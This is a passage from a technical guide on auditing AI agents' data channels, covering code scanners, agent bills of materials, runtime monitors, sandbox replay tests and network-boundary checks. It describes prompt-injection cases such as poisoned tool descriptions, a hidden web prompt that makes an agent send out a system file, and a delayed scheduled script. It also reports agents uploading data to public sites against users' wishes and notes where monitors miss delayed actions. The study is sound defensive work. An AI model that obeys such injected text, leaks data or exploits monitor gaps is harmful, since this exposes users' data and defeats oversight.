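- They used a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, meaning descriptions that contain hidden instructions for a model. The scan flagged 367 of 491 samples, or 75%. The paper also reports 100% detection where the description contained a recognised indicator, but a program that searches for those indicators could hardly do otherwise.
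- They scanned nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scan detected both of the Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it couldn't analyse JavaScript.

The seven JavaScript servers scored zero, which someone could take to mean they were safe, but sandbox tests detected all nine servers. A scanner needs a separate result for code it can't read, and an auditor should check which languages the scanner supports before trusting a low score.

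### Actions that need two tools

Reviewing each tool separately can miss a channel that exists only when two tools work together. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a news tool and a preferences tool. The news tool uses an API key and saves it in memory that both tools share. The preferences tool sends everything in that memory to an outside service. Each tool looks reasonable alone, but together they send the key to a company that doesn't need it.

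The program ACaM looks for such combinations. It first analyses the code to find where data can go, then asks a language model what parts of the code mean, such as whether a condition checks the user's privileges. The model's answers can add to the results of the code analysis but can't override them.

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 hand-labelled agents, 14 of which contained planted leaks. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and false alarms. ACaM scored 0.98, compared with 0.93 without the language model and 0.81 for language models working alone. The language models usually identified the secret and where it ended up, but they got the steps in between wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. An auditor needs those steps to decide where to block the leak.

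An ACaM run took about a minute and cost about 77 cents per agent on average, so a team could repeat it for each new version. ACaM reads only Python and marks code it can't resolve as "unknown" instead of safe.

### What an agent bill of materials adds

Software companies already keep inventories of what their products contain. NSA (2026), announcing updated US guidance, describes a software bill of materials as a "list of ingredients". The list helps a company check whether it uses a package with a newly discovered flaw. A list for the support assistant would name the framework and the package that connects to Slack, but it wouldn't show that the assistant can cause a refund.

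An agent bill of materials adds the agent's models, tools, data, permissions and connections. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes including prompts and the starting contents of memory, because these affect behaviour but aren't part of any software package. Its sample entry for a file server records which folder the server may read and which it may write to. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to see a server's tool descriptions and input formats, which influence what the agent does, as well as its package name. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes recording the version, declared permissions, dependencies and a hash of the content. The declared permissions would carry over the errors described in the previous section, so an auditor should also record the permissions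 found in the code.

The inventory also has to show how its entries connect. A list that includes a research agent and an email tool is of limited use if it doesn't show whether the agent can reach the tool. Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three bill-of-materials generators on 100 projects. Trusera's generator produced 3,615 entries and no links between them, while AgentFlow produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 links.

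Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a format that records, among other things, how much an agent may do without approval, which credentials it holds, what it remembers and what its logs contain. They compared it with three older types of inventory on 16 dimensions, giving half a point for partial coverage:

| Format | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | 1 |
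| AI bill of materials | 1.5 |
| Machine learning bill of materials | 2 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14 |

Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 dimensions themselves, so their format's score of 14 out of 16 isn't an independent measure of completeness. On 13 of the dimensions, their format gets full marks and every other format gets zero. Two of those 13, a comparison of versions by risk and a score for how well someone could investigate an incident, closely match features of their own software. The comparison is still useful for showing that older formats lack fields for approvals and credentials.

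The format is probably most useful for tracking changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the inventories of 13 agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all of them. This was an easy test, because the software compares two structured files and the changes were in the files. In practice, someone could add a tool to the agent without updating the inventory, and the software would miss it. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

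None of AgentRiskBOM's ten groups of fields is specifically for start-up hooks, reports to a vendor or programs that display replies. *Inspect with AgBOM*, a draft from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has six types of entry (packages, models, capabilities, knowledge, memory and tools), and none is specifically for those channels either. An auditor who only filled in one of these forms could leave out half of the support assistant's channels.

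Official guidance is less specific to agents. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists seven groups of minimum elements for AI inventories from the G7 (2026): metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A company could presumably record an agent's permissions under system-level properties or security.

CycloneDX, which maintains a common format for bills of materials, plans to record an agent's declared and observed behaviour separately in version 2.0. Declared behaviour would include the tools the agent may call and where it needs human approval. An auditor could compare the two to see which observed actions were not declared.

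### What the code doesn't show

Some programs decide what to load only while they are running, for example by installing a plugin, reading a list of tools from a database or asking an MCP server for its current tools. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) lists things that hide an agent's connections from code analysis, including plugins, remote MCP tools and functions that a program registers as it runs. AgentFlow missed nine risks, partly because of tools attached at runtime. ACaM has a similar problem with files. If a program builds a file's location from something the user types, ACaM can't tell which file the program will open, so it may not detect that the file contains a password.

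Other code runs on computers the auditor can't access. The support assistant's code shows which details `create_ticket` sends to the ticket company, but not what happens to them afterwards. The company's service might email the customer automatically or pass the case to a contractor. For a remote MCP server, the auditor may have only each tool's name, description and input format, all written by the provider.

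For closed software, the auditor has to rely on documentation and settings pages. Slack's code isn't public, so the entry for link previews depends on what Slack says and how the shop has configured it. A vendor may also be able to change a program's behaviour from its own servers. When xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads this way, the same copy of the program behaved differently afterwards, so an auditor couldn't have determined whether uploads were on by reading that copy, however carefully.

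Even with all the code available, finding a dangerous operation doesn't show that the agent controls it. Cui compares three tools that all contain the same instruction to run a command. In the first, the agent's input determines the command. In the second, the code replaces that input with a fixed value. The third accepts the agent's input but checks it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that searches only for the instruction would give all three the same entry.

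Cui's own program, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 agent projects. It found evidence that outside input could influence 41% of them, and signs of a safeguard for 13%. The remaining operations aren't necessarily harmless or unprotected, because the program traces data only locally and a safeguard may be elsewhere. AgentSecGraph also doesn't try to work out which account an agent will run under or what that account is allowed to do. For example, the code for `issue_refund` shows a request to the payment company, but the largest refund the agent can make may depend on a limit in the shop's payment account.

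## Checking the inventory by watching the agent run

By running the agent, an auditor can learn some things that its code doesn't specify, such as which tools a remote server currently offers or which file a program opens when a user types a particular name. A run can also reveal channels that the auditor overlooked. But it shows only what happened on that occasion, on the machines that were being recorded.

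In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had taken actions nobody wanted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) describes two of them. In one, an agent had already retrieved the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, several agents were told to use only local files, but a fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. An auditor could not have predicted either upload from a list of the agents' tools.

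### What each record shows

A framework's log is usually the easiest record to get. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) wraps each tool to log its name, inputs and result, and also logs messages between agents, with the sender and recipient. A log like this shows that a script ran, but not what the script did.

Bühler and colleagues get that information from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server. Scripts have to make these requests too. In one test, an agent checked a bibliography for invented references. Its log recorded a single step, in which it ran a short program to look up seven titles. The system calls showed that the program connected 35 times to Crossref, a catalogue of publications.

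| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework log | Tool calls, their inputs and results, messages between agents | What a tool's own code does, and actions that aren't tool calls |
| Process and file records on the agent's machine | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including by scripts | The reason for an action, and everything on other machines |
| Network log at the company's boundary | Destination, time and amount of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and requests that start elsewhere |
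| Messaging service's log | Messages posted, and perhaps the previews it fetched | Activity outside the service; customers may not have access to the log |
| User's display | Images and pages that the browser or app requests | What the agent did before it replied |

Process records also have gaps. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents software that can collect them in two ways. On Linux, it can follow a program's system calls. A more portable version takes snapshots at intervals, so it can miss a program that starts and finishes between two of them. It also detects file changes without identifying the program responsible. Wong and Chen warn that a missing event does not prove that nothing happened.

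Even the Linux version records only that a program opened a file, not which parts it read. If a script opens a password file and then contacts an outside server, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the script sent the password, but no proof.

Records on the agent's machine cannot show the request behind a link preview, because the messaging service makes it from its own servers. When the shop's server copies one of the support assistant's replies to Slack, the framework log shows the link, and the process record and network log show a connection to Slack. Only Slack and the linked host can record the request for the page, so the simplest way for the auditor to get a record of it is to own the linked host.

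### Control runs, marked data and test addresses

An auditor also has to separate the agent's activity from what the machine would have done anyway. A control run repeats a test with one element removed. For the support assistant, the auditor could record four situations:

- The assistant starts and nobody writes to it.
- A customer asks about delivery times.
- The customer asks the same question, and the reply includes a link.
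- The reply includes the link again, with Slack's previews turned off.

Traffic in the idle run can't be a response to a customer. If the linked host receives a request only when previews are on, the preview almost certainly caused it.

Pandey and colleagues ran most of the skills in their sandbox without a control run. Instead, they ignored any program or tool that appeared in at least half of all runs, assuming it belonged to the test agent. In the smaller group of skills that did have control runs, shell use and environment reads appeared in every control. The full study recorded each of these on 518 listings, so the counts may reflect the test agent more than the skills.

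Watching several runs matters because a model can do the same task differently each time. Bühler and colleagues ran the bibliography task three times with the same agent, model and starting files. All three runs passed the task's nine tests, but only one contacted Bing and DuckDuckGo. An auditor who had watched only one of the other two runs would have missed both destinations.

If an agent uses a channel in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

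(1 − p)ⁿ

If a channel appears in a third of runs, the chance of not seeing it is 30% after three runs and about 2% after ten. Rare channels take far more runs to detect. If a channel doesn't appear in 30 runs, it could still appear in up to about 10% of similar runs (with 95% confidence). Repeating the same conversation also doesn't show what the agent does when a customer asks for something else.

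A recording can also miss a channel if it starts too late. AgentSpy, the software that Bühler and colleagues built, starts recording after it has prepared the test environment. That suits their purpose of studying how an agent performs a task, but an auditor looking for start-up hooks needs to start recording earlier.

Marked test data shows which data left and where it came from. The auditor puts a different invented value in each place the agent can read, such as an order record, a help article and a fake API key, then searches every record of the run for those values. If the value from the order record turns up in a trace sent to the framework's vendor, the auditor knows both the source and the channel. If traffic is encrypted, the auditor has to search it before encryption or at the receiving end. A program may also compress the value, and a model may paraphrase it, so failing to find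 a marker doesn't prove that the data didn't leave.

Test addresses work best when each is unique. The auditor could use one address for an image in the chat window, another for a link in the same reply and a third for a link that only Slack receives. The auditor can then tell from the server's log which channel produced a request, and can usually tell from the requester's network address and software name whether a browser or Slack made it. Using a host the auditor owns also keeps the test data away from strangers.

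### Linking a request to the model's output

A process record may contain thousands of events, and the auditor has to work out which ones the agent caused. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by collecting two streams of events on a Linux machine. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption. It also records program starts, file openings and network connections using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system.

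AgentSight then links the two streams using three kinds of evidence:

- **Ancestry.** The program that acted is the agent, or the agent started it directly or through other programs.
- **Timing.** The action came shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** A file name, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious. In one test, an agent had instructions to build a program from the web, and the project's introductory file led it to a page with a hidden prompt. The agent read a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence from opening the page to sending the file, and condensed 521 events into 37. On three programming tasks with Claude Code, AgentSight increased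 running time by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at most.

The three signals together do not definitively establish what caused an action, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. Wong and Chen tested a simpler link, between a command in the agent's log and a process on the machine. Their software makes the link only if exactly one recorded process fits. When several processes fitted, it correctly made no link. But when the true process was missing from the record and one similar process remained, it linked the command to that process. In an audit, that mistake could lead someone to blame one agent for another's action, so Wong and Chen label such links as inferences.

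Their portable recorder also increased the running time of three test workloads, by medians of between 62% and 409%. These workloads mostly handled files and started programs, without a language model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to its total running time.

### Following effects through files

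AgentSight has more trouble with delayed actions. Suppose a prompt injection makes an agent write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. After the agent has closed, the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. The agent didn't start the scheduler, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window, so AgentSight doesn't link the connection to the agent.

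Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by attaching labels to the things an agent touches:

1. The agent sends a prompt to the model. AgentLoupe recognises the prompt before encryption and gives it a numbered label.
2. Any program that the agent starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled program writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file.
4. When another program later opens or runs that file, it receives the label too, even if the agent closed long ago.
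5. AgentLoupe groups events with the same label, so an auditor can trace the later action back to the original exchange with the model.

A new prompt starts a new label. If the session has already picked up an older label from a file, AgentLoupe records a link between the two instead of merging them. If it merged them, one widely used file could soon make everything on the machine appear to have the same cause.

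Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the first, the scheduled script, AgentLoupe linked the later network connection to the request that had produced the script. In the second, one session wrote a hostile instruction into a project's `AGENTS.md` guidance file. A separate session later read the file and ran a harmless test command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

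This could help with the earlier to-do list example, in which Monday's agent adds a task from a web page and Tuesday's start-up hook passes it to a new session. The record should at least show that Tuesday's hook opened a file written during Monday's session.

AgentLoupe's monitoring added 4.5% to the time Claude Code took to study a project, 8.0% to a code-writing task and 7.7% to compiling a program, averaged over five runs each. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% to the same tasks. Tracking labels accounted for most of AgentLoupe's extra time on the last two tasks.

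Its accuracy is much less certain. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels reach unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones. They also leave a direct comparison with AgentSight on delayed attacks to future work, so they are inferring from AgentSight's design that it would miss both cases. That inference is convincing for the scheduled script, since AgentSight follows only the agent and its descendants. But two successful cases give little evidence of how many false links an auditor would have to sort through on a busy machine.

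AgentLoupe stores its labels in the memory of one machine's operating system, so they wouldn't follow a file copied to another computer and can't follow a link into Slack.

### Replaying file access

MCP-FSD, the software presented in *My Credentials, Please*, combines planted data with control runs to test whether an MCP server's tools can read files they shouldn't. It first estimates which files a tool needs for its declared job. It then puts a fake credential outside that area and a harmless file inside it, and makes three tests:

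1. It runs the tool without a sandbox, with an input that points to the fake credential. The tool fails if its response contains the credential.
2. It runs the tool in a sandbox with an input that points to the harmless file. This has to work, or the sandbox would be blocking legitimate use.
3. It repeats the input from the first test inside the sandbox. The credential should no longer appear.

The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and sorted 4,806 of them by purpose and by what their tools could do. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could use files although their main purpose wasn't file handling. A server that remembers notes, for instance, has to save them somewhere, so this figure isn't a rate of security flaws.

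Replay testing confirmed 150 cases in which a tool exceeded its estimated area. In 136 of them, the planted text appeared word for word in the response and disappeared when the sandbox was on. The other 14 needed different evidence, such as a changed file. Dividing 150 by the number of servers would not give a failure rate, because the researchers counted individual tools and tested only those that looked suspicious in the code. Separately, they reported 13 findings to developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's Git server that now have public CVE numbers.

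One of the Git flaws required two tools. The first could add a file from outside the project to Git's storage, and the second could then display the file's contents. A test that checked only the first tool's response would have missed the flaw, because that response didn't include the contents. Version 2026.1.14 of the server blocks attempts to add files from outside the project.

MCP-FSD mainly detects data returned in a response. It doesn't systematically test whether tools can change or delete files, and it doesn't search for every risky pair of tools. The researchers also haven't measured how accurately it estimates what a tool should be able to access, so some of the 150 cases could be legitimate access that the estimate wrongly excluded.

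### Reading and running find different things

Pandey and colleagues both read and ran nearly all of their skill listings, and usually had a different model assess the record of each run. At least one method flagged 3,339 listings as risky, meaning they could expose a user to harm whether or not anyone intended it. Both methods flagged 978 of these, only reading flagged 1,653, and only running flagged 708.

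An auditor who only read the files would therefore have missed 21% of the flagged listings, and one who only ran the skills would have missed half. It is tempting to go further and estimate how many risky listings both methods missed. Ecologists do something similar to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share has marks. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂ and m fish are in both, the estimated total is

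N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Reading flagged 978 + 1,653 = 2,631 listings, and running flagged 978 + 708 = 1,686. The formula gives

N ≈ (2,631 × 1,686) / 978 ≈ 4,536

Running flagged 37% of the listings that reading had flagged. If it also flagged 37% of all risky listings, as the formula assumes, the 1,686 listings it flagged would imply a total of 4,536 risky ones. Both methods would then have missed about 1,200.

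That estimate is invalid because the two methods didn't measure the same thing. Reading flagged unvetted third-party components on 703 listings, while running flagged them on one. Running flagged more listings for harm that could spread beyond the component where it started, 730 compared with 526 for reading. Pandey and colleagues say these gaps don't show two methods measuring one property with independent errors.

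The overlap is also hard to interpret. A listing counts among the 978 if reading it revealed an unpinned package and running it revealed data leaving the sandbox, although neither finding confirms the other. The study also has no record of a model assessing the runs of 535 listings, so those listings presumably had little chance of being flagged by running them.

These problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. Methods that look for different things overlap less, which makes the estimate too high, but both methods may flag a large skill that does many things, which lowers it too much. Nobody can tell from the published counts which effect is stronger, so 4,536 isn't useful even as a rough figure.

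The comparison gives auditors good reason to both read the files and watch the agent run. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills that included a set-up script for changing an agent's permanent configuration. None of the skills' files mentioned the script, so the test agent never ran it, but someone reading the folder could have found it. Conversely, if a tool gets its destination from a database, an auditor may see that destination only when the tool runs.

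### Testing the support assistant

The auditor read the imaginary support assistant's code and settings and listed ten channels. The auditor now tests the deployment itself, including the Slack channel. The test uses an invented customer with a marked order number, and the auditor asks the assistant to include a link and a picture from a test server in its reply.

| Channel | Seen in the run? | Evidence, or reason it didn't appear |
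|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | Yes | Framework log |
| `create_ticket` | Yes | Framework log, ticket system |
| Handoff | Yes | Framework log |
| `issue_refund` | No | No test conversation led to a refund |
| Image loading | Yes | Request from the customer's browser to the test server |
| Link preview | Yes | Request from Slack to the test server |
| Trace export | Yes | Connection to the framework's vendor |
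| Start-up hook | No | The assistant was already running when recording began |
| MCP process | No | The assistant was already running when recording began |
| Local log | Yes | File record |
| Update check | Yes, and new | Connection to an unfamiliar host |

The run shows seven of the ten listed channels and one new one, which brings the total to 11. The new channel is an update check from a library that the framework installs, and the auditor hadn't read that library's code.

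| Source | Channels found | Share of the 11 known |
|---|---|---|
| Documented tool list | 2 | 18% |
| Code and settings | 10 | 91% |
| Run | 8 | 73% |

The three channels that didn't appear should stay in the inventory. The auditor could restart the assistant while recording to catch the hook and the MCP process. The payment company's test mode could be used to trigger a refund without moving money. These tests would raise the run's coverage, but they wouldn't change the total unless they revealed another channel.

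Eleven is still a lower bound. The framework might send an error report only after a crash, or contact another server once a month. A customer with a business account might get different tools. The auditor still can't see what the ticket company does with each case.

The formula for estimating fish populations would be especially misleading here. Reading found ten channels, running the agent found eight, and seven of these were the same, so the formula gives 10 × 8 / 7, or about 11.4. Since the two methods found 11 different channels in total, the inventory would appear almost complete. But both methods miss some of the same channels, including anything that happens inside another company's service, and the formula can't count channels that neither method had a chance to find.

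### Checking policy at the network boundary

An inventory also shows where a company can enforce its rules. Many companies check tool calls, but an agent that writes its own code can contact a service without calling the tool meant for it. Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, discussed this problem in a March 2026 talk. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a set of third-party notes, quotes the talk's slides and transcript.

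Stripe's developers label each tool with details such as whether it changes a live system and how sensitive its data is. The agent framework uses these labels to determine whether a person has to approve the call. Stripe also has a proxy for outgoing network traffic, and any service that uses a language model needs extra review before its developers can open an outside connection.

For agents that write code, Bullen described a further check that was still in development. It would work as follows:

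1. The agent runs in a sandbox whose only route to the network is a proxy.
2. Stripe's developers label the addresses of its internal services, much as they already label tools.
3. A script that the agent wrote tries to contact one of those services.
4. The proxy finds the label for that address and allows the request, blocks it or asks for approval.

The proxy doesn't have to distinguish requests made by a declared tool from those made by a script. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Bullen, 2026), an abstract for an April version of the talk, confirms the use of controlled egress and tool labels but doesn't mention the sandbox proxy, so the idea is better treated as a proposal than as something Stripe has shown to work.

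Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, an Internet-Draft by an independent inventor, makes the broader demand that if an agent can cause the same effect through an MCP tool, a web request, a browser, a shell or a file, each route must either apply the check or be unable to cause the effect. Das reports no tests of the design, but the requirement is useful for reviewing existing designs. For example, a company that requires approval for its refund tool should also ask whether a script could send the same request to the payment company.

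| Action | Can a check on tool calls stop it? | Can a check at the sandbox's network boundary stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls `create_ticket` | Yes | Yes |
| A script contacts an internal service | Only by stopping the shell call that starts the script | Yes |
| The framework exports a trace | No | Yes, if the framework runs inside the boundary |
| A file tool deletes a local file | Yes | No |
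| Slack fetches a link preview | No | Only by blocking the message to Slack |
| A customer's browser loads an image | No | Only by blocking the reply |

A network check can also miss actions taken through approved services. Bullen noted that an agent could leak data by writing it to a public Google Doc. A proxy that only recognises Google's domain would allow this, so Stripe's rules for connected services can also reject accounts that don't belong to the company. Lecture slides from UT Austin list other examples, including pushing code with Git, commenting on a proposed code change and publishing a software package. All of these can go through hosts that a programming agent needs for ordinary work.

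Web search causes a similar problem. Stripe's agents use a search service from OpenAI that returns stored results without contacting the live web. Bullen acknowledged that the agent's query still leaves the company, since "it just gets egressed by OpenAI". The network boundary can't control what a remote provider does with a request.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes one deployment at one time. The auditor should repeat the relevant parts when someone changes the model, the framework, an MCP server, a skill, a hook or a permission. Connecting the agent to a new chat program also calls for a new test, even if the agent's code hasn't changed, because the program may preview links or load images.

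Some changes come from outside the company. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 2,830 of the 2,871 skill listings that declared a dependency had at least one without a fixed version, so the code they run could change between audits. Vendors can also change settings on their servers, as xAI did when it stopped Grok Build's uploads. Fixing versions reduces unexpected code changes, but only repeated tests can detect changes to a vendor's server settings.

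Repeating every test each day would be impractical, so a company can instead compare new network and process records with the inventory and alert the auditor to any unfamiliar host or program. This would have caught the support assistant's update check the first time it ran. It wouldn't catch a new preview feature in Slack, so the auditor should also regularly send a fresh test link through each messaging program.
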